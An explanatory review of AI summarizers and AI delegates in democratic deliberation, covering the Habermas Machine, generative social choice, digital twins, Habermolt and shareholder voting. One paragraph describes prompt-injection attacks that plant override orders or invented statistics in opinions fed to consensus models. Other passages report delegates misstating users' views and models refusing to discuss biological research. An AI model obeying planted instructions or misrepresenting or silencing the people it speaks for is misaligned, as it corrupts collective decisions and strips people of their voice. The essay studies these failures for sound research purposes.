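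Part of this gap may be appropriate, because a short summary should give less space to a rare view than to a common one. To avoid this problem, Kim and colleagues gave eight models the same 182 comments under different names and occupations, producing over 106,000 summaries. When a comment supposedly came from a street vendor instead of a financial analyst, its summary preserved about 1% less of the meaning and used language 0.7 school grades simpler. Gender made no difference, the results for race were inconsistent, and added spelling mistakes had almost no effect. The effect of occupation is small, but the rarity of a view cannot justify it, because the comments were identical. An agency could remove names and occupations before summarizing, but this would hide when a nurse is writing about hospitals.

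### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a summarizer to find wording that a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasized the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants.

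Up to five people each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each person would rank these drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick the best ones. The participants then rank the selected drafts and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements and selects among them in the same way. Finally, the participants rank the selected revisions and choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

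Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, a small majority. The machine wrote each statement in seconds, while the mediators took minutes. Groups were less divided afterward, which didn't happen when people only read one another's opinions.

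*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses what using the system in politics would require. It reports that the system's first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more, so a summarizer need not neglect minorities. The simulated election accounted for most of the statements' popularity, so the system's fairness depends on predicting everyone's ranking equally well. If the second model misreads people who write in nonstandard English, they lose influence, much as they would with a confusing ballot. Tessler and colleagues recommend showing participants the system's predictions, which would let them correct such mistakes.

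The experiments used small groups, and a statement that thousands of people can endorse may be too bland to be useful. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters, and people could check the statement at each level. But layers can distort the result. If each statement followed the majority below it, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters could determine the outcome, though they would be only 216 of the 1,000 residents. The Habermas Machine gives minorities more weight than majority rule does, but nobody has shown that it would still do so through three layers.

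A more basic objection is to seeking agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organized around reaching consensus. An official who receives only a statement that everyone could accept may not learn what people still disagree about. Tessler and colleagues point out that the system could be told to report disagreements too.

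### Several statements instead of one

Pol.is keeps disagreement visible by grouping participants who vote alike on one another's statements, then reporting statements that represent the different groups or appeal across them. Governments in Taiwan, Australia and elsewhere have used it for national policy. It reports statements in participants' own words, so no model can soften them. But it can report only what participants wrote, and moderating its conversations takes a lot of work.

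*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements and gives a mathematical guarantee about the resulting list. The guarantee prevents the list from entirely ignoring a group that is large enough to deserve a statement and agrees on one. Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, with each statement matched to 20 of them. If 20 or more people would all rate some other statement "excellent", for example, then at least one of them must rate her own matched statement at least that highly.

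They tried this with the opinions of 100 Americans on abortion policy, which produced five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements. Of these people, 84 felt that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because people judged for themselves how well a statement expressed their view.

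The original guarantee assumes that the model writes the best possible statements and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. A sequel, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves a version that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also limits the total number of words and divides them according to how many people hold each view. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, two sentences of equal length would represent everybody but suggest an even split. The paper's rule gives the majority nine-tenths of the space.

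Giving each view space in proportion to its support can't be the only standard for summarizing a consultation. If 40,000 replies are reduced to 1,000 words, a group would need 800 members to be guaranteed a 20-word sentence. That standard wouldn't guarantee a sentence to 300 people whose homes a new road would destroy, or to a single engineer who noticed that a planned bridge was unsafe. American agencies must respond to significant comments however few people make them, and courts can strike down rules when agencies don't. A summarizer for such an agency therefore has to look for important points as well as common ones.

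### Hearing more people

Without AI, government analysts usually identify themes from only a subset of public responses, and a trained team then sorts the rest, according to Incubator for AI. Consult looks for themes in all the available responses. Human reviewers often disagreed even when they started from the same suggested themes, so replacing Consult with people would not remove judgment from the process.

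Consult saves a lot of time. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* that it sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Checking every response in that time would have left less than two seconds for each, so presumably no person checked most of them. In a UK Government press release, Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, said that Consult helped officials move to the policy questions sooner and still be confident that they had heard respondents' strong views.

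As an example of slow consultation, Tessler and colleagues cite the 20 years that American patients, doctors and advocates took to rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI to let far more people deliberate, but warns that models must represent minority views faithfully. The benefit to participants is limited because, as *Habermolt* notes, they still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. Some developers therefore want agents to take part for absent people.

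A government can also hear what people want without responding to it. *Lost in Translation* (2025) studied how three governments consulted citizens about AI and concluded that none was truly responsive. Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after its consultation closed. The government said that citizens' comments had improved the document, but it kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify what had changed. Even a perfect summary of the comments would not have changed the roadmap if the government had already made up its mind. Still, when a government publishes an accurate summary, citizens can at least see which demands it has ignored.

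### Whether a summary can bind

A government that trusted its summaries might go further and set policy directly from them. Revel and Pénigaud oppose this. They think there is no collective will apart from the procedures that represent it, so they regard a summary as only a "reasonable representation". It reflects real changes in what people want, but it is also an interpretation and can be wrong. They compare it to a compass, which helps people find their way without prescribing a route. In the case of the 100 comments about the high street, there is no answer to whether residents most want parking or buses until someone decides how to group the requests.

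They want summaries to help people recognize themselves as a public and reconsider their own views in light of others'. They warn against using AI summaries to make binding decisions, and against politicians using them to justify what they had already decided. The abstract of *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, published by The Living Library, similarly opposes using language models in formal democratic decisions but supports using them in public discussion. Tessler and colleagues likewise intend the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals that people can reject.

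Elections depend on procedure too, so that dependence can't be the whole reason. The same votes can produce different winners under different voting rules, and the results still bind. But voters know the rule in advance, each vote counts in a known way, and anyone who doubts the result can ask for a recount, which residents can't do with a language model's summary. A process like the one Fish and colleagues designed is closer to an election because its rule for choosing statements is public, but the ratings it counts are a model's predictions.

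Calling a summary advisory doesn't guarantee that officials stay in control. If a minister reads nothing else and always follows the leading theme, whoever chose the themes has much of the real authority over her decisions. To use the summary as guidance and still decide for herself, she needs some way to see what people wrote.

### Tracing a summary back to the comments

Several newer tools link their output to its sources. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system that analyzes submissions on the European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act and lets officials trace any extracted claim to its source paragraph. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) presents a tool that answers questions about comments from local residents. The tool must cite a comment for every factual claim, indicate when the evidence is insufficient, and cite both sides where comments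 conflict.

These links let an official catch invented claims and misleading paraphrases, but they don't reveal what is missing. The local-government tool retrieves ten comments for each question, so every sentence in its answer could be properly sourced even if hundreds of other comments contradicted it. In Canada, about four-fifths of the summaries' key phrases also appeared in participants' answers, but fewer than a fifth of the participants' key phrases appeared in the summaries. The second figure doesn't prove bias, because six sentences couldn't have contained every phrase, but it does show how much a summary can omit while using the public's own words.

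Checking that a summary is faithful therefore also requires tracing each comment to where it ended up. Mahajan has built a tool that lets people check whether a summary represents their submission, and lets officials see which groups a draft covers badly before they publish it. Someone who wrote about bus fares could learn that her comment was grouped under "better buses" and object to the label. Few people will check, but a residents' association or a journalist could check for many of them.

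An auditor could also test a summarizer the way they would test a delegate, by reversing the position in 500 of 5,000 comments and running it again. If the summary stayed the same, officials would know that it could miss a change of mind by a tenth of the participants. Outsiders can run this test only if they have the comments. Mahajan could audit Canada's summaries because the government had released the responses under an open license. Publishing comments can compromise privacy, since they often include names and home addresses. The local-government tool removes these automatically but keeps the names of elected officials, who are accountable for what they said.

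## How an AI delegate is built and how well it stands for one person

Developers build an AI delegate by giving a language model information about a person and having it predict what she would say or choose. The delegate has to speak for her even on questions she may never have mentioned, whereas a summary covers only what she wrote and may leave some of it out.

Developers can put information about a person in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views on society. They gave a model each person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. Other researchers use questionnaires, or have software pick out the past answers closest to each new question. On *Habermolt*,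 each agent starts from its user's views.

Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of people's choices until it reproduces them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes an early experiment of this kind, which first appeared in 2024. Volunteers in Brazil had chosen between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programs. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The experiment is part of research on augmented democracy, the idea that software agents could let citizens take part in far more decisions than they have time for.

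A principal can correct a prompted delegate more easily than a fine-tuned one, because she can read the prompt and change any sentence that misstates her view. Fine-tuning changes the model in ways she can't read, so she would have to notice the error in its answers.

### What the delegate doesn't know

No delegate knows everything its principal wants. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, assume that it fills the gap with the model default. On average, its output is

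output = *λ* × her preference + (1 − *λ*) × model default,

where *λ* rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more about herself. Suppose she wants to spend 80% of a budget on parks, the default is 50%, and *λ* is 0.6. The delegate asks for 68%. If she changes her mind and wants only 30%, it asks for 38%. Her preference has moved by 50 points and the delegate's request by 30, so *λ* is the delegate's responsiveness. A person who happened to want exactly 50% would get perfect agreement from a delegate that knew nothing about her.

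Telling a delegate more takes time, and Chen and colleagues assume that full disclosure would take infinite effort. They work out how much two people would reveal if a joint decision were the average of their delegates' outputs. Someone whose views are close to their delegate's default reveals nothing, because correcting a small error isn't worth the effort. If the two people are on opposite sides of the default, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away. If they are on the same side, one may leave the explaining to the other. In a town that used delegates, residents with unusual views would therefore have to do most of the explaining, and those too busy to do so would end up partly supporting the default.

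### The equal-outcomes standard

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a formal test of whether a delegate is good enough. A delegate represents someone if replacing that person with the delegate leaves the expected value of the group's outcomes unchanged. *V*(*π*, *τ*) denotes the participants' average payoffs when they behave in the way *π* under the procedure *τ*. If *π*\* is how the real people behave and *π*′ is how the same group behaves with a delegate in it, the test requires *V*(*π*\*, *τ*) = *V*(*π*′, *τ*) for every procedure under consideration. A delegate's score is its largest shortfall across those procedures, so one that did well in votes but badly in discussions would fail if the group used both.

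Jarrett and colleagues think it would be too strict to require a delegate to say exactly what the person would have said in every situation, because much of what people say has no effect on the result. If a resident would have told a long story about her rent, her delegate can write "housing costs too much", as long as the procedure treats the story and the short statement the same way.

They also consider it too weak as a measure, because no copy is perfect and small differences can compound. A slightly different comment leads to a slightly different draft, the other participants react to that draft, and the delegate must respond to a situation its principal would never have faced. If each round had a 95% chance of going as it would have with her, the chance that all ten rounds did so would be about 60%.

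In a large group, a useless delegate can pass the equal-outcomes test. If 80 of 100 residents want a park and a delegate that votes at random replaces one of them, the park still wins. Replacing all 100 with such delegates would make the result random. The test is therefore informative only if it replaces many people at once or includes decisions close enough for one vote to change the result.

Jarrett and colleagues saw something similar in their experiment. They used 1,662 sessions in which groups of three to five people in Britain worked out a joint statement with the Habermas Machine. They fine-tuned delegates on most of the sessions, then had them write the critiques for people and questions absent from the training data. The fine-tuned delegates led to revised statements with almost the same estimated payoffs as the real critiques, whether they replaced one participant or all of them.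 Delegates without fine-tuning did clearly worse. But when a larger model compared the statements, even the weakest delegates came within 13% of the real critiques if they replaced one person, and within 30% if they replaced the whole group. The system that wrote the statements tended to disregard unusual critiques, which limited the harm from one bad delegate but would also have limited the influence of one unusual person.

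The delegates in this experiment were versions of Chinchilla, an old model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. They replaced people only in the critique step, after the real participants had written their opinions. A model also estimated how much participants would have liked the results, so no participant confirmed feeling well represented. Jarrett and colleagues wanted to use delegates to test decision procedures in advance and did not recommend them as substitutes for accountable people.

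### Predicting one person

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, by Park and colleagues, made accurate personal delegates seem close. Its agents matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, 69% of the time. Participants matched their own answers 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the agents did 85% as well as the participants, though they still got about three answers in ten wrong. A revised version of the paper puts this relative figure at 83% for agents given interviews, 86% for agents given interviews and survey answers, and 74% for agents given only demographic facts.

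In the Brazilian experiment, the best model correctly predicted 77% of choices between two policies, compared with 50% for random guessing. Models often predicted choices more accurately than the rule that people prefer whatever their own side's candidate proposes. But some models changed their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the two policies, so a delegate's vote could depend on how the options are listed.

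Researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere later ran a much broader test using "digital twins", models that answer as particular people (Peng, Gui and colleagues, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025). They built the twins from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions. They then put 1,784 of these people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from politics and privacy to luxury goods. Accuracy measured how close a twin's answer was to its human's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when its human answered 5 scored 0.833.

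| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the twins captured differences between people on the same question, where 1 is perfect. The 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat but brought the twins' answers almost no closer to their humans' answers. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no information about its human than to the human's own. Correlations were lower on political questions than on others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1, the study's main model.

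These results are a reason not to judge delegates by agreement. A delegate given only 14 facts about a resident is about as accurate as one given 500 of her answers. But if she changes her mind about a new road, the 14-fact delegate will vote as before unless her party, her ideology or another of the 14 facts also changes. It would also cast the same vote for two neighbors with the same 14 facts, even if they disagreed about the road.

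The errors were also systematic. Peng and colleagues found twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The twins expressed more acceptance of algorithms in hiring than their humans did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If delegates shared that tendency, they would be particularly ill-suited to vote on how far a town should rely on AI.

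Even a long public record doesn't ensure that a model represents everyone equally well. In another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from two decades of votes, speeches and documents. Each agent rated how well party press releases on later proposals represented its lawmaker. For comparison, a model rated the same press releases based on what the lawmaker had said about those proposals. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68 for Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservatives' views may be more varied, or that their speeches less often state what they want done. Errors in the comparison ratings may explain part of the difference, since a model produced those too.

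### Predicting a population

Models predict the views of a whole population better than those of an individual, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60 residents want a park and 40 want a road, and the delegates of 20 people on each side vote the wrong way. The total is still correct at 60 to 40, but 40 people have had votes cast against their wishes.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, measured both kinds of accuracy with a long-running panel of Dutch households. They gave models people's background and earlier survey answers and asked the models to predict those people's answers from 2023 onward. In one of the two tasks, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of individual answers without any information about the people and 53.1% with a profile and the most relevant past answers. The same information reduced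 the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers by 42%. The models were most accurate for people with common patterns of answers and least accurate for people with rare ones, whom a delegate would most need to distinguish from the crowd.

In November 2026, *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* compared Claude Opus 5.5's predictions with the real spread of answers in opinion surveys. Correcting the predictions would have meant moving about 6 of every 100 respondents to a different answer, and only about 3 on a set of new questions. That might be accurate enough for a council that wants a rough idea of public opinion, but accuracy about groups is not guaranteed either. The averages of Peng and colleagues' twins were about as far from the truth as averages from a random sample of ten people.

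Predicting individuals more accurately does not always make the totals more accurate. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that fuller profiles sometimes improved one of these and worsened the other. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes how a prediction can also score well while missing the differences between demographic groups. The models were more accurate in only 7 of 164 comparisons than a prediction that simply gave every group the survey's overall answer.

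Simpler methods are still hard to beat at predicting an individual's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a lookup of how people with similar backgrounds answered. None did better than the lookup on the General Social Survey, and on an international survey of values they fell 14 to 22 percentage points short. Stronger models have appeared since most of these tests and may do better. But a model can't infer what a person thinks about a local road if nothing it knows about her is related to that opinion. Asking her about the road would probably help more than asking another hundred questions about her personality.

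### Stated, predicted and reflective preferences

All these tests assume that the right answer is whatever the person says when asked, but a delegate could aim at something else. Suppose a resident opposed a bus lane two years ago, when she drove to work. She has since sold her car and would support the lane if asked today. If she spent an evening studying the traffic figures, she would decide the lane was in the wrong place and oppose it again. A delegate that follows her recorded statement votes no, one that predicts her current answer votes yes, and one that predicts her considered view votes no for a reason she has never thought of.

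Behavior is further evidence of what people want, but it can conflict with what they say they want. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student who keeps asking a model for direct answers. A system that learned from this habit would give her more of them, even though hints would serve her wish to learn. Similarly, a delegate that inferred a resident's politics from her clicks might conclude that she cares mostly about crime.

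Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a model judges people's interests instead of predicting their votes. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters. Four models first predicted how each voter would vote on a policy, and then estimated how good a "yes" or a "no" would be for that voter in each of the next six five-year periods, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score for a vote was

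*U* = *u*₀ + *αu*₁ + *α*²*u*₂ + … + *α*⁵*u*₅,

where *u*₀ is the estimate for the first period and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. A second version simply weighed short-term against long-term interests.

The choice of *α* can decide a delegate's vote. Suppose a new rail line would score 40 for a resident during construction and 70 in every later period, while not building it would score 60 in every period. Her delegate votes against the line if *α* is 0.7 and for it if *α* is 0.8. In this case, whoever sets *α* determines how her delegate votes, and she may never have heard of *α*.

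When the models gave most weight to the long term, their votes on contested policies moved toward the model default. Agreement with the default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was largest for the Republican voters. The models' votes on their behalf matched the default 19% of the time when the models predicted how they would vote, and 62% when the models judged their interests.

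Fulay and colleagues also found a benefit to long-term judgments, which generally brought votes closer to the experts' view on subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions. But the models' defaults agreed with the experts on all of these subjects, so the result could reflect either better judgment or a stronger pull toward the default. The voters were also fictitious and the models are now old, so it remains unclear whether real people would endorse votes that a current model cast in their interest.

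Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), which concerns what a very powerful AI system should aim for on humanity's behalf, goes furthest in this direction. In Fulay and colleagues' summary, such a system would act on the values people would have with better information, clearer reasoning and longer reflection. This is appealing because few people want a delegate to carry out their mistakes. But someone has to decide what information the imagined person receives, in what order, and when she has thought for long enough. Different choices could lead her to different conclusions.

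A principal also has much less power to correct a delegate that predicts what she would think after reflection. She can compare a delegate's votes with her recorded statements, and she can check a prediction of her current view by answering the question herself. But if the delegate predicts that she would oppose the bus lane after reflection, her disagreement doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, because she hasn't done the reflecting. She could test it by reflecting on the question herself, but then she would no longer need the prediction.

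Even a perfect prediction of her current view would not give her everything that voting does. People often work out what they think while deciding, as they read the arguments or notice that they dislike the option they were about to choose. If a delegate spares her this work for ten years, she may have few current views left to predict, and the delegate will have to rely on old answers or the model default. Her right to vote also includes the right to vote in a way nobody expected. If the council counts her delegate's prediction, she keeps that right only if she hears about the vote in time and can override the prediction.

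### Delegates for shareholders

Some researchers want to try delegates in companies before using them in politics. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, consider mutual funds, whose managers vote on investors' behalf at company meetings, usually without knowing what those investors want. Some funds now let investors choose among ready-made voting policies, such as one that favors environmental proposals, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot at Vanguard, a large American fund company. Other reformers have proposed assemblies of about 150 randomly chosen investors, which would allow real discussion but leave out almost all investors.

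Under the plan, each investor would answer questions about her background and her views on company policy, and update her answers when they changed. A model would estimate the probability that she supports each proposal. The fund would weight that probability by her share of the money and add up the results across investors.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, and this could reverse the result. Suppose a fund has 100 investors with equal holdings. The model assigns 60 of them a 55% chance of supporting a climate proposal and the other 40 a 10% chance. With rounding, the proposal has 60% support. Without rounding, it has 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%. The unrounded figure is the better estimate of support if the probabilities are accurate, but rounding gives each investor a definite vote that she can check and dispute.

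Investors would learn how their delegates voted and why, and could correct them. A correction can't change a vote that has already taken place, so notice beforehand would give investors more control. Fulay and colleagues also suggest that a delegate could show an investor what she might conclude after more study and let her accept or reject that conclusion. The delegate would then act as an advisor on the hardest questions, and the investor would decide.

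They acknowledge the risk of gradual disempowerment, but argue that small investors have so little influence now that delegates could give them more. This is a good argument for investors who tell their delegates what they want, but a much weaker one for the rest. If a fund gave everyone a delegate and most people ignored it, as they ignored Vanguard's pilot, the model default would determine a large part of the fund's vote, and the fund could still claim that the vote reflected its investors' views.

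A delegate can't take a bribe, but it reads text that other people write, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for it. Fulay and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they describe AI representatives as "incorruptible". Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks of this kind on seven fairly small models that write consensus statements, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments. The attacks replaced one participant's opinion with a text such as an order to ignore the original task or an invented statistic. The models were widely vulnerable, most of all when opinion was almost evenly divided, which is also when a little manipulation can change a result. In a shareholder vote, every delegate would read the same proposal, so its author could try to influence all of them with one hidden sentence. A separate model that screened the texts caught over 99% of the attacks, though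 Gudiño-Rosero warns that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated ones.

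## Trials of AI delegates in group decisions

Most tests of AI delegates compare a model's predictions with answers that people have already given. These tests can't show how a delegate behaves in a discussion, or whether the person it represents checks what it has done. Two projects published in 2026 put delegates into discussions, one on a public website and one in experiments at Google DeepMind. In 2025, AI delegates cast real votes in a blockchain-based organization.

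### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a website where people's AI agents debate political and ethical questions for them. Each agent interviews its user in casual chat and saves what it learns in a memory, a free-text document that it uses in every debate. The user decides how often the agent looks for new debates. It joins a debate if it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion on her behalf, though she may not know that the debate exists. She can also send the agent to a particular debate, and it then interviews her on the topic before joining.

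Each debate produces a single statement for the group. An agent can write another statement if it judges that the proposed ones miss an important position. Every agent ranks all the statements, and a voting rule, the Schulze method, compares them in pairs to pick the winner. A statement that beats each of the others in these comparisons wins.

Debates have no rounds, so a new statement may appear after most agents have ranked the old ones. The platform then inserts it in the middle of each existing ranking, and agents can move it when they next visit. Until then, the new statement's position in a user's ranking reflects neither her judgment nor her agent's.

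Users can edit the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statements their agents wrote, and the platform recalculates the result after each edit. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by her agent that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent her, based on a comparison of the agent's actions with the memory. This check can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. If the agent misunderstood her in the interview, an opinion that repeats the misunderstanding will look accurate.

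### Opinions that sound alike

*Habermolt* reports on 140 debates in which 159 agents wrote 2,404 opinions. The developers measured how similar in meaning the opinions within each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory, without consulting their users, had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

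The developers suspect that the model's default opinions were replacing the information agents had about their users. Agents that users had connected themselves probably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar (0.747), which suggests the cause is not specific to one model. Agents with more notes on their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15).

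Other explanations are possible. Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who complete one may have more distinctive views. The platform also instructs agents to state a clear position in the first sentence, which could explain some of the identical openings. Nobody asked the 54 users whether they agreed with what their agents wrote.

The developers also compared the platform's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using ten debates. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the users and how easily a government could act on it. The platform's statements were the most representative but scored only about 2 out of 5 for being actionable. Telling a model to read all the opinions and write something specific produced much more actionable statements, but the judges disagreed about whether these were representative. One preferred them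 to a baseline statement 26% of the time and the other 87%. Only the users could settle this, and they did not take part in the comparison.

### A right to correct that few people use

Of the 91 people whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but most probably never looked at what their agents had written. Accuracy alone is unlikely to explain so few revisions. Agents had written about 15 opinions each on average. If every user had 15 opinions and corrected any that was wrong, the agents would have to be right more than 99% of the time for so few users to make a correction. The interview-based agents that Park and colleagues built got about three in ten survey answers wrong.

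Those who did look often found that their agents had overstated their views. One user changed a claim that AI was "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others wanted their agents to acknowledge a second option alongside the first. The platform's instructions may have caused some of these errors. To prevent bland opinions, the developers forbade agents to use words like "however" or to present both sides, but some people hold qualified views.

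Asking an agent for a rewrite did not always work. In 12 exchanges, users criticized an opinion; they saved a new version in nine and gave up in three. In one of those three, a user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still concluded in favor of a world government.

Correcting one of an agent's opinions doesn't correct the others it has already given. Suppose an agent's memory wrongly records that its user opposes nuclear power, and the agent has given that opinion in 12 debates on energy and climate. If she notices one of these opinions and corrects it, the agent usually updates its memory too, and its later opinions reflect the change. The other 11 stay as they were, because the platform stores each opinion as a finished text. It also keeps no record of which part of the memory led to which opinion, so it can't find the ones that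 need changing. The user would have to look for them herself, which takes longer the more debates her agent has joined.

The platform also can't tell whether she is correcting an error or has changed her mind, because it records only that she replaced one text with another. If the agent made an error, its other opinions on nuclear power never represented her, and any closed debate included a view she didn't hold. If she changed her mind, the old opinions were accurate when the agent wrote them. The developers suggest asking users which of the two happened. They also propose dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each entry to the opinions it influenced, so that the platform could apply a correction to all of them.

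A right to correct a delegate gives people control only to the extent that somebody uses it. Habermolt's users behaved much like the imaginary town's residents, who rarely checked their delegates, but the users had less reason to check because their debates decided nothing. People might check more often if their taxes were at stake, but Vanguard's investors had money at stake and few of them even chose a voting policy.

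### Influence in simulated discussions

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether delegates have equal influence once they are in a discussion. Their "pluralistic agents" are AI agents that each represent one person. Most of the experiments used personas instead of real people. A language model invented 368 Americans with life stories, and agents interviewed these personas and represented them in groups of five.

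At first the groups wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and they agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round. In 90% of cases, the rule a persona most wanted appeared in its own group's policy. But in 69% of cases, that rule also appeared in the policy of a group where nobody had represented the persona. Judging by the 90% figure alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much the delegates had achieved.

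The researchers therefore switched to a task that forces disagreement, dividing a budget among four priorities. In each round every agent sent one message, and then a separate AI system, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget. The measure of influence was how close the final budget came to the one the persona wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

If a persona wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the similarity is 90.

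The researchers randomly varied six things across 5,947 of these simulated deliberations. Personas got closer to the budget they wanted when their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, argued for exact percentages or spoke later in the round. Arguing more analytically made no difference. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less.

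A second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations and only Google's Gemini models, shows how large such effects can be. The first two figures are the average effect extended over the whole range the researchers tested.

| Change | Added similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative agent instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Arguing for the persona's exact percentages | 2.5 |
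| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

For comparison, the final budgets of groups that included a persona were 6.2 points closer to that persona's wishes than other groups' budgets on the same topic. If the effects of the two instructions add together, a persona with a long-winded, stubborn agent would gain about 6.5 points over one with a terse, cooperative agent. The instructions could therefore matter about as much as having a delegate in the group.

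A Gemini model wrote all the budgets, so these results may not apply to a human chair, who might lose patience with long messages. But in a town that used a similar system, two residents with the same views would have unequal influence if one had learned how to instruct her agent or had paid for a better model. That conflicts with Pettit's requirement that citizens share equally in control. Human meetings also favor people who talk a lot, but a person can't become more persuasive in a meeting by typing one line of instructions.

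A town could easily reduce some of this inequality by limiting the length of messages and rotating the speaking order. It could also require every delegate to use the same model, but then all the delegates would share the same default. Agents that exaggerated, demanding more than their personas wanted, did no better than agents that stated the true figures, and in the main experiment they did worse.

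A delegate may also refuse to take part. Anthis and colleagues started 6,000 deliberations in the main experiment but dropped 53 because models refused to discuss biological research. A resident whose delegate refused would have no voice on that topic unless she noticed and spoke for herself.

### What people thought of their delegates

The same study included an experiment in which 746 Americans each helped make three budgets, in random order and on different topics. For one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. For another, an agent interviewed her and then spoke for her while she followed the discussion. For the third, a single AI system interviewed her and wrote the budget by itself.

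Most participants preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, representation by an AI delegate 6.9 and the single AI system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. When participants compared all three processes at the end, delegates closed only a little over half of the gap.

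Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. But perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion, so a more accurate delegate might not have satisfied them. One participant wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". People seem to value being in control separately from being well served. Some participants, however, were glad to have a delegate because they struggled to keep up with the AI agents in direct discussion.

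The other members of every group were AI agents, so the experiment did not compare delegates with an ordinary meeting between humans. When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly on whether they would prefer it to having a delegate.

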